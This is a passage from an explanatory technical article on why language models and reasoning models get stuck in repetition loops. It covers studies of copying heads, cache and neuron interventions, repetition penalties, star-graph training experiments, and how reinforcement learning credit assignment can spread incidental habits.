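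After ordinary text, the model gave the looping words a high probability from the first cycle. With the bare copies, the probability started much lower and rose sharply around the second cycle. The choice of prompts explains part of this difference, since the ordinary texts were selected as ones the model would continue with those words.

Mahaut and Franzon also converted each attention head's output into token scores, and compared the score of the token that would continue the cycle with that of its strongest rival. Two heads favoured the continuing token both after ordinary text and with the bare copies. After ordinary text, these heads became fully active only once the text contained two copies of the sequence. Before then, many heads across the network each favoured the continuing token slightly. With the bare copies, most heads had almost no effect, and a few favoured the rival more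 strongly as the cycle went on.

This suggests that a loop can start because much of the network favours the same obvious continuation, and that the copying heads take over after one or two repetitions. The evidence is only correlational, because Mahaut and Franzon recorded the heads without switching any of them off. In the smallest model they tested, with 70 million weights, the same two heads dominated in both cases, so the difference may depend on model size. Mahaut and Franzon leave open whether models learn to repeat because it improves their predictions or repeat only as a fallback when no better prediction is available.

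Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *FOCUS & RePAIR*, put the distinction between starting and staying into a formula:

$$P(\text{loop}) \le R \cdot \rho^{\,\ell}$$

$R$ is the chance of entering a loop, $\rho$ is the highest chance of remaining in it at any step, and $\ell$ is the number of steps it must last to count as a loop. If $\ell$ is 50, lowering $\rho$ from 0.99 to 0.90 makes the bound more than 100 times smaller, while halving $R$ only halves it. A modest rise in the probability of the alternatives can therefore stop long loops even if the model enters loops just as often.

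To test how easily a loop can be avoided, they generated 1,000 continuations with a Llama model and found where each loop began. They replaced the first two tokens of each loop, choosing from the model's two most probable candidates, and let the model continue. The looping rate fell from 26.6% to 10.8% under greedy decoding and from 5.9% to 0.7% with top-p sampling. The result for top-p sampling is less impressive, because sampling again would probably have avoided most of those loops.

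Lee and colleagues also pruned the model, removing parts of it so that it needs less compute to run, and then fine-tuned what was left. Greedy looping rose to about 63% whether they removed whole layers or parts of each layer, which counts against the idea that loops come from one faulty component. They attribute the increase to the pruned network often putting nearly all the probability on one continuation where the full network gave others a similar probability, which leaves fewer ways out of a loop.

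### Cutting the copies out of memory

Researchers can test more directly whether loops depend on earlier copies by stopping the heads from attending to them. Programs that run transformers cache what the heads need from each earlier token to avoid recomputing it at every step. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *LoopGuard* that during a loop some heads attend almost entirely to the last stretch of text. They suggest that this is stable because, in many models, position affects attention only through the distance between two tokens. Once the text repeats with a fixed period, each new token stands in nearly the same relation to its surroundings as the token one period earlier, so the attention pattern repeats too.

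Some programs save memory by discarding the cached tokens that have received the least attention, which can make repetition worse. In a loop, these are the tokens outside the repeated stretch, so the program discards the varied text that might have led the model out of it.

The LoopGuard method monitors the last 256 tokens for signs of a loop, such as a low share of distinct tokens. If the signs persist, it deletes the repeated stretch from the cache. It keeps the start of the prompt, a thin sample of older text and some recent text outside the repetition. The tests used two small models, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama 3.2 1B, and prompts designed to cause loops.

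| Cache method | Answers that looped |
|---|---|
| Keep everything | 93.5–100% |
| Keep the opening tokens and the most recent ones | 97.2–100% |
| Keep the tokens with the most attention | 99.8–100% |
| LoopGuard | 1.3–2.7% |

The models looped almost every time even with the whole text in the cache, so discarding tokens cannot be the main cause. Deleting the copies of the repeated text stopped nearly all the loops without changing the weights, which is good evidence that loops persist through attention to those copies. Pruning the cache continually, whether or not a loop had formed, still left a looping rate of 79.8%.

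LoopGuard intervened almost five times per answer on average, which suggests that the models kept falling back into loops. The prompts are also extreme. One set contains instructions to draft, self-correct, expand and repeat, so some of the repetition arguably just follows those instructions.

### Editing neurons

If copying sustains a loop once it has begun, a small change to the network might stop the loop from forming. Hiraoka and Inui (2025) identified "repetition neurons" and changed the probability of repeated tokens by altering these neurons' activity. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025) reduced repetition by switching off neurons in particular layers, while preserving the model's ability to learn from its prompt. This suggests that looping is at least partly separable from useful copying. *Understanding the Repeat Curse in Large Language Models from a Feature Perspective* (2025) examines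 features, which are patterns of activity that can involve many neurons.

In *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026) edited the weights permanently and checked complete answers. They used four models from Google's Gemma 4 family that loop when writing long lists. Asked for the 88 constellations, the smallest model, E2B, gave 47 mostly correct names and then "Volans" for the remaining 41.

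To find candidates, they estimated how removing each neuron would affect the probability $p$ of the looping word. Removing a neuron reduces its activity $a$ to zero, and the effect on $\log p$ is roughly that change in activity multiplied by the slope:

$$\Delta = -\sum a\,\frac{\partial \log p}{\partial a}$$

The sum runs over the positions in the recorded text. If $\Delta$ is negative, removing the neuron should make the looping word less probable. The estimate takes little compute but is crude, so the researchers tried edits to the leading candidates and kept the edits that stopped the most loops with the least harm to benchmark scores.

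In one of E2B's loops, the model gave the first part of "Scorpius" a probability of 0.99997. Switching off the attention or the neurons in any of three neighbouring layers reduced that probability to below 2%. Yet permanent edits in those layers did not stop the looping, and one made the model repeat a different constellation instead. The edit that worked reversed the output of a single neuron a few layers earlier. Removing that neuron changed the probability of the looping word by less than 0.0001 at any one position, but this small effect apparently built up over hundreds of tokens.

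Reversing this neuron eliminated all 13 loops in the 128 answers that the researchers had used to choose the edit. In 96 new answers, it prevented five of six loops but caused three others. Adding a second neuron to the edit gave better results. The other models needed different edits.

| Model | Parts edited | Loops in the 128 answers used to choose the edit | Loops in 96 new answers | Average with random edits of the same size, in the new answers |
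|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 2 neurons | 13 → 0 | 6 → 1 | 4.6 |
| E4B | 3 neurons | 14 → 2 | 18 → 2 | 14.6 |
| 31B | 1,062 neurons | 14 → 1 | 13 → 3 | 8.6 |
| 26B | 3 "experts" (blocks of neurons) | 10 → 3 | 9 → 6 | 5.6 |

Random edits also reduced looping, so some of the benefit may come from disturbing the network in any way. The chosen edit clearly did better than the random ones in E4B and 31B, though not in the 26B model, which is good evidence that the chosen neurons contribute to these loops in E4B and 31B. It is less certain how far this extends to other tasks, because every loop in the new answers came from a reworded version of a prompt the researchers had already used, and their two entirely new prompts caused no loops even in the unedited models.

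Different loops seem to involve mostly different neurons rather than a fixed set of "loop neurons". When Lazaridis and colleagues repeated the ranking on different loops from the same prompt, the top 100 neurons overlapped by only about 10% in E4B and 20% in 31B. In 31B, removing only the neurons that ranked high for both of two television series reduced the number of loops in 64 answers from 13 to between 9 and 11, while removing the top neurons for each series separately left none. These results are consistent with Mahaut and Franzon's view that different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour.

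Stopping a loop also doesn't guarantee a good answer, since the edit can't supply missing information such as an episode title. After the edit, E2B's lists covered 70% of the correct items, down from 80%. When the researchers let the two larger models write up to 8,000 tokens on the hardest prompts, exact repetition fell, but the models more often used all the tokens correcting themselves. Unfinished answers rose from 32 to 38 out of 48 in 31B, and from 34 to 39 in 26B.

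Training can also stop a model from looping without getting it to finish its answer. One method uses pairs of continuations from the point where a loop began, and trains the model to prefer the one that doesn't loop. With Qwen3.5-4B, this eliminated all 181 loops in 400 answers, but 113 of those 181 answers still ran to the length limit. Reversing 100 neurons in the same model reduced the number of loops only to 104.

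### Repetition penalties and what they cost

A repetition penalty changes the model's scores without changing its weights. If a token has already appeared, the program divides its score by the penalty when the score is positive and multiplies it when the score is negative. Suppose the right token has a score of 10 and has appeared before, while a wrong one has a score of 8 and hasn't. Without a penalty, the right token is about seven times as probable. A penalty of 1.15 lowers its score to 8.7, so it is still twice as probable. A penalty of 1.3 lowers its score to 7.7, which makes the wrong token more probable.

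Lazaridis and colleagues found damage of this kind when they asked E4B for a long Rust program, with 30 attempts at each setting. At a penalty of 1.3, 22 attempts reached the length limit, and at least 20 of these contained corrupted code. The model used the command `writeln!` and then, apparently because of the penalty, switched to `writable!`, which does not exist. Errors also appeared in ordinary sentences, such as "I cannot help with thus" instead of "I cannot help with that".

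No corrupted code appeared at a repetition penalty of 1.15, or in the 31B model even at 1.3, possibly because its right tokens have a larger lead over the wrong ones. The test used a single prompt, so it doesn't establish a safe value. On the hardest list prompts, a penalty of 1.15 raised the number of answers that the unedited 26B model finished from 14 to 29 out of 48, while editing the weights without a penalty lowered it from 14 to 9. The penalty barely helped the 31B model, which finished 18 answers instead of 16.

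### When a model cannot keep repeating

The opposite failure also occurs, in which a model asked to write one word over and over eventually drifts into unrelated text. According to Lazaridis and colleagues, *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models* (Yona et al., 2025) traced this failure to the circuit behind attention sinks. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a great deal of attention regardless of its meaning.

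A run of one word could disrupt such a circuit because of how attention heads combine information. A head's output is a weighted average of information from the tokens it attends to. In the first layer, identical tokens carry identical information, so averaging them gives the same value whatever the weights. After a long run of "poem", the output is therefore almost what it would be if "poem" were the first word of the text. The repeated words may then become attention sinks, which disrupts the normal use of attention. This failure is also a byproduct of training, in this case of the mechanism that marks the start of a text. Yona and colleagues applied a targeted change to activity in this circuit.

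### Data or weights

Researchers who study training data and researchers who study circuits often offer different explanations of repetition, although the data shape the circuits. Nicolás Vera Zúñiga, who wrote the *Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census*, compared 17 released models to see whether those trained on the same text repeat in the same way. He started each model from 96 random pairs of tokens and used greedy decoding:

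$$x_{t+1} = \arg\max_x \; p(x \mid x_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Each model saw only the last two tokens at each step. In eight of the 17 models, at least 30% of starts ended in a single token repeating forever, and at least 30% ended at the same token.

The most informative comparison is among models trained on the same large collection of text, the Pile. In each of these four, the most common destination was a line break:

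| Model | Starts that led to a line break | Starts that ended in one token repeating forever |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia, 160 million weights | 43% | 43% |
| RWKV, 169 million | 47% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion | 54% | 0% |
| GPT-Neo, 2.7 billion | 59% | 4% |

All four models went to the line break about equally often, but only Pythia stayed there. Vera Zúñiga suggests that the training text determines where a model ends up, and something else about the network determines whether it stays. Size doesn't explain the difference, because Pythia models from 70 million to 1 billion weights all stayed, and GPT-Neo models from 125 million to 2.7 billion did not. Being a transformer doesn't explain it either, because GPT-Neo is a transformer like Pythia but failed to stay, as did RWKV, which is not a transformer.

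He also compared a Pythia model with a version trained on the Pile with near-duplicate documents removed. The share of starts that ended in one repeating token hardly changed, at 46% and 43%. But both models trained on the same amount of text, so the second went through its smaller collection about one and a half times, which brought some repetition back into its training data.

Vera Zúñiga accepts that a comparison of finished models cannot refute training experiments like those of Li and colleagues. The model families also differ in their tokens, the order of their training data and many other choices, and he does not claim to know which matter. Pythia was the only family that stayed among those he could compare on the Pile, so the pattern might not hold for other text.

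His measure is also narrow. When he gave models the last 16 tokens instead of two, the share of starts ending in one repeating token fell to zero in four of the six models he tried. He has not established how the measure relates to loops in ordinary output. With only two tokens, an induction head also has almost nothing to match, so the census probably reveals little about the copying that sustains longer loops.

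## Tests of why reasoning models get stuck in loops

Copying circuits can keep a loop going, but they don't explain why a model stops making progress on a problem. The question matters most for reasoning models, some of which loop heavily though similar chatbots hardly loop. Much of their reasoning returns to earlier points, as when a model restates the question, rechecks a step, or drops an approach and starts again.

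Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, measured looping in nine released models. They then trained small transformers on an artificial task in which they knew the right probability of every move. A reader later noticed that the small models had mistakenly been learning from the padding added to bring short sequences up to a common length. Pipis and colleagues retrained them and published corrected figures, and the main conclusions still held. The error did not affect the tests on released models.

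### Students that loop more than their teachers

Pipis and colleagues counted an answer as looping if it contained the same 30-token sequence at least 20 times. The problems came from the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students. Each model wrote 20 answers to each problem at each of six temperatures, with a limit of 30,000 tokens and no repetition penalty.

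The definition is strict because mathematical working often repeats itself for good reasons. When the researchers required only ten tokens to occur ten times, the measured looping rate for QwQ-32B rose from 4% to 49%. But nearly all the extra cases they inspected were harmless, such as a long expression that the model had to keep writing out.

| Model | Greedy answers that looped |
|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 1.5 billion weights | 76% |
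| Same, 7 billion | 49% |
| Same, 32 billion | 37% |
| Llama distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 8 billion | 54% |
| OpenThinker3, 1.5 billion | 30% |
| OpenThinker3, 7 billion | 10% |
| QwQ-32B, the teacher of both OpenThinker3 models | 4% |
| Phi-4-reasoning | 43% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 45% |

Looping became rarer as the temperature rose, and larger models in a family looped less. The most informative comparison is between the smaller OpenThinker3 model (the student) and QwQ-32B (the teacher), which wrote the student's training answers. If the student had learned the teacher's probabilities exactly, greedy decoding would choose the same token from both models at every step, so both would loop equally often. Most of the student's loops must therefore come from places where it learned the wrong probabilities. This assumes the training text was a fair sample of the teacher's writing, but it is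 hard to see why developers would have selected answers that encourage looping.

Models also looped more often on harder problems. Pipis and colleagues ranked the problems in each exam paper by how often a model solved them at temperature 0.8, then compared the five hardest with the five easiest. With greedy decoding, the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped in 51% of its answers to the hard problems and 13% of its answers to the easy ones. This fits the idea that imperfect learning causes loops, since a student model presumably learns hard steps worst.

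Unlike the other models, the two Phi-4 models looped more on easy problems. They often found the answer and then got stuck announcing how they would present it, repeating sentences like "We'll produce answer in plain text." A model can get stuck this way only after solving the problem, so it happens more often when the problem is easy.

### When going back is easier than going on

Learning errors could produce loops in several ways. One begins with a student that cannot tell which step a problem needs. Suppose there are $n$ equally common kinds of problem, and each kind needs a different next step. The teacher takes the right step with probability $1-p$, and with probability $p$ it goes back and restates something. The student cannot tell the kinds of problem apart, so it must use the same probabilities for all of them. If $q_0$ is its probability of going back and $q_i$ its probability of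 taking step $i$, its average loss is

$$L = -p\log q_0 - \frac{1-p}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log q_i$$

This is lowest when each probability equals the step's frequency across all the problems, so $q_0 = p$ and $q_i = (1-p)/n$. With $p = 0.3$ and $n = 5$, the student goes back with probability 0.3 and takes each forward step with probability 0.14. The teacher's most probable move is the right step, at 0.7, but the student's is going back, so greedy decoding makes the student go back every time. With $p = 0.3$, three indistinguishable steps are enough to cause this.

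The student in this example has the lowest loss that its limited understanding allows. It was trained to go back 30% of the time, as the teacher does, but under greedy decoding it goes back every time because it can't tell the other steps apart.

To see whether transformers behave this way, Pipis and colleagues used a star graph, a kind of map that Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) had used to demonstrate a weakness of next-token prediction. A start point leads to a hub with five branches, each four steps long. The goal is at the end of one branch. The model reads a list of all the connections, along with the start and the goal, and then writes a route. The points are labelled differently on each map, so memorising routes doesn't help.

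Most moves are easy to learn. To go back, the model only has to copy the start point, and from a point along a branch there is only one way forward, which the model can look up in the list. But at the hub, it has to work out which of five branches leads to the goal. Ordinary training fails to teach the model this, even though the network is large enough to do it.

The training routes moved towards the goal with probability 0.7 at each step and jumped back to the start with probability 0.3. A transformer with 85 million weights, trained on two million of these routes, often went back and forth between the start and the hub under greedy decoding. It reached the goal in only 5.5% of tests, while picking a branch at random would have succeeded 20% of the time. When the branches were two steps long instead of four, the same network learned the right choice at the hub, did not loop and nearly always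 reached the goal. The chance of jumping back was 0.3 in both sets of training routes, so the difficulty of the choice must have caused the looping and the failures.

A network can also be too small to learn the choice. On a version of the short-branch task with more labels, the full 12-layer network never looped with greedy decoding, but a two-layer network went back from the hub about 10 times per test and a one-layer network about 53 times. The formula doesn't fully explain these loops. It predicts a probability of 0.3 for going back, but the average, with each test counted equally, was 0.36 in the two-layer network and 0.53 in the one-layer network. Pipis and colleagues suspect that small networks go back too often because the move is common and simple to learn.

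### Mistakes that persist from one attempt to the next

A model can also loop when no choice is especially hard to learn. In another version of the task, each training route followed a randomly chosen branch to its end and, if the branch was wrong, returned to the start, where a branch was again chosen at random. The correct probability of each branch was therefore always 0.2. The trained network's probabilities were off by only around 0.05, but greedy decoding always takes the most probable branch, so even errors this small can make the model repeat the same wrong branch.

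The network tended to repeat these errors, ranking the same branch first on 80% of consecutive visits to the hub. If the errors had varied between visits, it would soon have tried other branches. On average, it took its most-used branch about 12 times per test, and it reached the goal in only 44% of tests.

The network may repeat a choice of branch because it copies its earlier choice from its own text. To check this, Pipis and colleagues looked at the branch that the network ranked second. Greedy decoding doesn't take this branch, so there is no new choice to copy, yet the second-ranked branch was also the same on 60% of consecutive visits, compared with about 20% expected from random rankings. Copying could still explain some of these matches, because a branch now ranked second may have been ranked first, and therefore taken, on an earlier visit. But the result is good evidence that the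 errors partly reflect how the network processes each map.

This task is a severe test of greedy decoding, because even a perfect learner would face a five-way tie at the hub. Pipis and colleagues therefore tried a version with ten branches in which the training routes favoured the right one, taking it half the time and each of four wrong branches 12.5% of the time. A learner that cannot tell the branches apart, but can recognise one it has already tried, does best by giving that branch a probability of 0.125 and splitting the other 0.875 among the remaining nine, about 0.097 each. Greedy decoding then returns to the branch that has just failed. The trained network looped heavily, as this reasoning predicts, and reached the goal in 15% of tests.

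Changing the training routes can prevent this. In the five-branch task, the researchers lowered each tried branch's probability by 0.1 and divided the difference equally among the untried ones, so after one failure the failed branch had a probability of 0.1 and each of the others 0.225. Under greedy decoding, a network trained on these routes never revisited a branch and always reached the goal. Distilling from answers that try something new after each failure might help real models in a similar way, but Pipis and colleagues did not test this.

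### How a few looping examples lock a loop in

In the task where going back is the easy move, the probability of going back from the hub did not rise as the loop continued. But real models usually show self-reinforcement, where repetition becomes more likely as a loop continues. In two loops by the smaller OpenThinker3 model, the probability of the top token rose towards 1.

Pipis and colleagues reproduced this by replacing 0.1% of the training routes with ones that went back and forth endlessly between the start and the hub. The probability of going back then rose towards 1 as a loop continued. At temperature 0.2, the average number of returns from the hub per test rose from about 6 to 34.

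Arithmetic shows how so few examples can have such an effect. An ordinary route goes from the start to the hub and straight back with probability $0.7 \times 0.3 = 0.21$, while a looping route always does. Six round trips in a row are therefore about 11,700 times as probable in a looping route as in an ordinary one, because $1/0.21^6 \approx 11{,}700$. This ratio easily outweighs the odds of 999 to 1 against a route being a looping one, so after six round trips a good predictor should assign a high probability to a seventh.

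The loss did reward continuing a loop in this experiment, but only in one example in a thousand. The model then applied what it had learned to loops it had started itself. Pipis and colleagues suggest that a few pretraining documents that repeat some text many times could have the same effect on real models. The required share depends on the task, however. When the network's only problem was persistent small errors, loops had to make up 1% of the routes to produce a similar rise.

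### What a higher temperature repairs

Developers usually recommend running reasoning models at a fairly high temperature to avoid loops. The table shows the effect this can have on the probabilities at a single visit to the hub, for the student that gives 0.3 to going back and 0.14 to each of five branches.

| Temperature | Student goes back | Student takes the right branch | Teacher takes the right branch |
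|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.2 | 90% | 2% | 99% |
| 0.5 | 48% | 10% | 84% |
| 1 | 30% | 14% | 70% |

At temperature 1 the student leaves the hub most of the time, but it still hasn't learned which branch to take. In the experiments, this made its routes much longer than necessary. When the training routes sometimes explored wrong branches, the student averaged 67.4 steps at temperature 1, 2.74 times the perfect learner's 24.6. It reached the goal within the token limit in 72% of tests, while a perfect learner nearly always did.

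Sampling with temperature worked much better when the learning errors were small. In the task with five equally likely branches, it raised the success rate from 44% to about 99%, and at temperature 1 the routes were as short as a perfect learner's. Randomness therefore works well against a slight bias between options, but it cannot replace what the model has not learned.

Released models behave similarly. At high temperatures, the OpenThinker3 models seldom loop, but they still write longer answers than QwQ-32B. This only weakly supports the explanation, because small models may be long-winded for other reasons.

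A model can also loop without repeating itself word for word. *When Does In-Context Search Help?* (2026) counted how many wrong answers to AIME problems, from Qwen models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, kept resuming a line of reasoning that the model had already rejected. For the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 83% of wrong answers did this under greedy decoding and 48% under top-p sampling. The figures for the 14-billion-parameter model were 44% and 28%. In *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, Farid (2026) tested a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters on school mathematics. The model scored best at its developer's recommended temperature of 0.6, and at lower temperatures it rethought the same step until it ran out of tokens.

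### From the star graph to real answers

The star graph results show that these learning errors can cause loops in a transformer, but not that they cause most loops in released models. To look for a link between the errors and loops in a released model, Pipis and colleagues studied two AIME answers in which the smaller OpenThinker3 model looped. They cut each answer off where it got stuck and let both that model and its teacher, QwQ-32B, continue from there.

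One problem pairs up twelve letters to make six two-letter words, and asks for the probability that the last word in alphabetical order contains G. The student kept repeating that the letters of each word are in alphabetical order. With greedy decoding from the cut-off point, the student always fell into a loop and the teacher never did. The researchers also sampled 50 continuations from each model at temperature 0.7 and used GPT-5 to check each one for a useful insight. GPT-5 marked 34 of the teacher's continuations as containing one, compared with 1 of the student's. Both models were continuing the same text, so the difference must lie in the models themselves.

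The other problem asks how many arrangements of the digits 1 to 8 are divisible by 22. The student repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again, which resembles the persistent errors in the star graph. GPT-5 judged that the student escaped the contradiction in 19 of 50 continuations sampled at temperature 0.7, and the teacher in all 50. The student eventually escaped it under greedy decoding too, but then got stuck rechecking the same sets of three digits that add up to 17. The teacher also got stuck when it continued from this later point with greedy decoding, so confused text can apparently make a model loop even if that model would not have written the text itself.

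Two answers are a small sample, and another language model did the judging. A more basic problem is that nobody can list every next step a model could take in ordinary mathematical prose, let alone give the right probability of each. Pipis and colleagues acknowledge that they have not measured how much each kind of error contributes to real loops.

Their evidence also comes mostly from distilled models. They argue that reinforcement learning can produce the same errors, because it resembles training a model on the best of its own answers, which may also contain steps that are hard for it to learn. The only direct comparison is between the two Phi-4 models. Phi-4-reasoning-plus had a further, light round of reinforcement learning and looped about as often as the other.

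### Statement loops and number loops

In *Circular Reasoning*, Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026) built a set of 700 problems that tend to cause loops. Some require long calculations, such as finding a square root to hundreds of decimal places. Others are logical paradoxes, or puzzles that require keeping track of many steps, such as the Tower of Hanoi. Duan and colleagues distinguish numerical loops, which repeat digits, from statement loops, which repeat sentences.

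| Model | Numerical loops | Statement loops |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1, 7 billion weights | 17.1% | 44.9% |
| Same, 14 billion | 19.1% | 37.1% |
| Same, 32 billion | 14.0% | 36.0% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 18.9% | 10.4% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 22.0% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 26.4% | 4.3% |
| Qwen3 base model, 8 billion | 20.6% | 1.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1, with reasoning on | 4.4% | 0.3% |

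Numerical loops were about as common in base models, which have had only pretraining, as in reasoning models. Statement loops were rare in base models and in chatbots without reasoning training. This fits Pipis and colleagues' suggestion that reasoning models loop more because their training text contains so much restating and backtracking.

The two studies also seem to conflict on whether size and distillation affect looping. Duan and colleagues report no significant correlation between looping and either factor, and conclude that limited capacity is not the cause. But in both families in the table, statement loops became rarer as size increased. Numerical loops did not, and in Qwen3 they became more common. Combining both kinds of loop and several families hides this pattern. Duan and colleagues' results do show that distillation need not make looping worse. An 8-billion-weight Qwen3 model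 distilled from a later version of DeepSeek-R1 had statement loops in 6.3% of its answers, fewer than the ordinary Qwen3 model of that size.

A numerical loop typically starts when a calculation produces a long run of repeating digits, such as a string of zeros, and the model cannot get out of the pattern. Numerical loops persisted even at temperature 1. A statement loop usually starts when the model cannot find a solution but keeps trying. Just before the loop, words like "But" and "Wait" become more frequent and receive more attention from the rest of the network. It is unclear whether these words help cause the loop. A stuck model would probably write them anyway, and Duan and colleagues did not test what happens without them.

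They also found that a model's internal activity starts to repeat before its wording does. When they grouped sentences by this activity, the model cycled through the same few groups while still varying its words. A monitor based on the activity gave warning of 64% to 76% of statement loops, depending on the model, typically 40 or more sentences in advance. It also raised false alarms in 24% to 34% of answers that did not loop.

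### Newer and larger models

Looping still occurs in more recent models. *ExpConCAD* (2026), a paper on a system that turns written descriptions into 3D designs, reports that Qwen3.5-27B repeated itself until it ran out of space in 8.5% to 10% of cases, mostly the harder ones. The same system did not loop when it used GPT-5.

*Jais 3* (2026) reports results for the widest range of model sizes, all from one family of Arabic-centred models. The developers counted an answer as looping if a passage repeated at least four times in a row and covered at least 60 characters, and averaged the results over temperatures of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. They measured looping after supervised fine-tuning, after a short training stage designed to stop loops, and after reinforcement learning.

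| Weights | After fine-tuning | After training against loops | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 billion | 31.1% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 3.7 billion | 15.9% | 0.9% | 0.4% |
| 7 billion | 14.1% | 1.5% | 1.1% |
| 32 billion | 6.5% | 0.4% | 0.3% |
| 36 billion | 9.9% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| 375 billion | 5.4% | 1.9% | 0.8% |

The fine-tuned models loop less as they get larger, as Pipis and colleagues would predict. The 36-billion-weight model doesn't fit this trend, but it uses only about 4 billion of its weights for each token. The fall in looping during reinforcement learning is harder to interpret, because some of the rewards included a penalty for repetition. In Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-1.2B-Thinking*, looping also fell, from 4.3% to 0.4%, during reinforcement learning with such a penalty.

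The training against loops in *Jais 3* follows a method from Liquid AI's *Reducing Doom Loops with Final Token Preference Optimization*. A program finds the token that begins the first repeat and collects up to 20 plausible alternatives from the model's predictions at that point. Training then raises the scores of these alternatives relative to the token that started the loop, while holding most other scores nearly constant. In Liquid AI's own tests, this reduced Qwen3.5-4B's rate of looping under greedy decoding from 22.9% to 1%.

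The models also scored higher on benchmarks, although the training contained no new mathematics or code, so they must often have had a workable next step ranked below the one that led back into the loop. But Liquid AI found that after one round of training, other tokens could start loops elsewhere, and it recommends further rounds. Counts of exact loops may also exaggerate the benefit, since Lazaridis and colleagues found that answers that no longer loop can still run to the length limit.

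Liquid AI's results also help explain why higher temperatures seem to suit reasoning models. Before the training, an early version of its 2.6-billion-weight model scored better as the temperature rose and loops became rarer. After the training, both this model and Qwen3.5-4B did best with nearly greedy decoding and got worse as the temperature approached 1. At least in these two models, randomness seems to have helped mainly by letting them escape loops.

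## How reinforcement strengthens habits it was not meant to reward

In the Jais and Liquid AI models, looping fell during reinforcement learning that included a penalty for repetition. Most habits have no such penalty. When a program checks only the final answer to a maths problem, stutters and odd phrases in the working don't affect the reward. Training can still make them more or less common, because the update acts on whole rollouts, including any habits that appear alongside whatever earned the reward.

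### Where the update comes from

Reinforcement learning tries to raise the average reward. For a single question, let $p(y)$ be the probability that the model writes the answer $y$, working included, and $R(y)$ the reward for it. The average reward is

$$J = \sum_y p(y)\,R(y)$$

The training program needs the gradient $\nabla J$, which is how $J$ responds to small changes in the network's weights. The checker's verdict on a given answer doesn't depend on the weights, so only the probabilities change, and $\nabla J = \sum_y R(y)\,\nabla p(y)$. No program can add this up over every possible answer. But $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, so

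$$\nabla J = \sum_y p(y)\,R(y)\,\nabla \log p(y)$$

This is an average over the answers the model actually writes, and a sample of rollouts is enough to estimate it. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its logarithm is a sum:

$$\nabla \log p(y) = \sum_t \nabla \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

$R(y)$ multiplies the whole sum, which is why every token gets the same factor.

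The program can subtract a baseline $b$ from every reward without changing the average update. The probabilities of all answers add up to one whatever the weights are, so $\sum_y \nabla p(y) = 0$ and the term with $b$ disappears. Subtracting it makes the estimate less noisy. Engineers call the difference $R - b$ the advantage.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, give a fuller derivation, in which different tokens can get different factors. A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so the program can leave those out if rewards arrive along the way, but this doesn't help when the only reward comes at the end. The baseline can also vary from token to token if a second network estimates, from the text so far, how likely the answer is to succeed. If that estimate jumps from 30% to 90% at one sentence, most of the credit goes to that sentence. An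 older algorithm, proximal policy optimization (PPO), usually works this way, but the second network takes a lot of computing power, and many developers of reasoning models do without it.

A popular alternative is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model writes a group of answers to the same question, and the program compares them with each other:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

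*Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that each token in answer $i$ gets the advantage $A_i$, regardless of its position. If the answers in a group are all right or all wrong, there is nothing to compare, so the group has no effect.

### A stutter in eight rollouts

Suppose a model writes eight rollouts. Four are right and earn a reward of 1, and four are wrong and earn 0. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each right rollout has an advantage of +1 and each wrong one −1. Suppose the model stuttered at a certain point in its working in three of the right rollouts and one of the wrong ones. The net push on the stutter is $3 - 1 = +2$, so the update makes stuttering more likely. Of the four rollouts without the stutter, one was right and three were wrong, so the net push on not stuttering is $1 - 3 = -2$.

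| Rollouts that contain the stutter | Net push on the stutter |
|---|---|
| 3 right, 1 wrong | +2 |
| 2 right, 2 wrong | 0 |
| 1 right, 3 wrong | −2 |
| All 8 | 0 |

Reinforcement learning strengthens everything in a successful answer and weakens everything in an unsuccessful one. Its net effect on a habit depends on whether the habit is more common in the successes than in the failures. Training on outcomes alone won't remove a useless phrase that occurs in every rollout (the last row of the table) or spread it further, because the phrase is equally common in both.

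The stutter gets the same push of +2 whether it helps the model, perhaps by giving it room to check a step, or merely occurs more often in a style of working that succeeds for other reasons. In Sober's terms, there is selection *of* the stutter, but we can't tell from the group of eight whether there is selection *for* it, meaning that the stutter itself contributed to the success.

The push can also arise purely by chance. If the stutter has nothing to do with success and the model stutters half the time, the expected push is zero. But each rollout adds a variance of $\tfrac14$, so the push from one group has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8 \times \tfrac14} \approx 1.4$. The push is exactly zero in only 27% of groups and +2 or more in 14%. A group like the one in the example is therefore weak evidence that stuttering is linked to success.

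Over a long run, a real correlation usually outweighs chance. If the stutter occurs in 60% of right rollouts and 40% of wrong ones, the expected push is 0.8 per group. After 100 groups (ignoring the change in the stutter's own frequency), that adds up to 80, while the standard deviation from chance alone is only 14. But if a habit becomes more common by chance, only chance can reverse the rise. The random pushes also get smaller as the habit becomes nearly universal. At a frequency of 99%, the standard deviation for one group is only 0.28, so a habit that has drifted that far could stay for a long time. Biologists call a similar process in small populations genetic drift. Drift of this kind is one possible explanation for the odd repeated words in the reasoning of OpenAI's o3.

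Correlation and chance would operate even if the training program followed the derivation exactly. Real programs depart from it for practical reasons, and those departures can favour some habits systematically. (None of this is needed when the reward itself favours a word, as it did with the model that mentioned goblins.)

### Cues that come with the right answer

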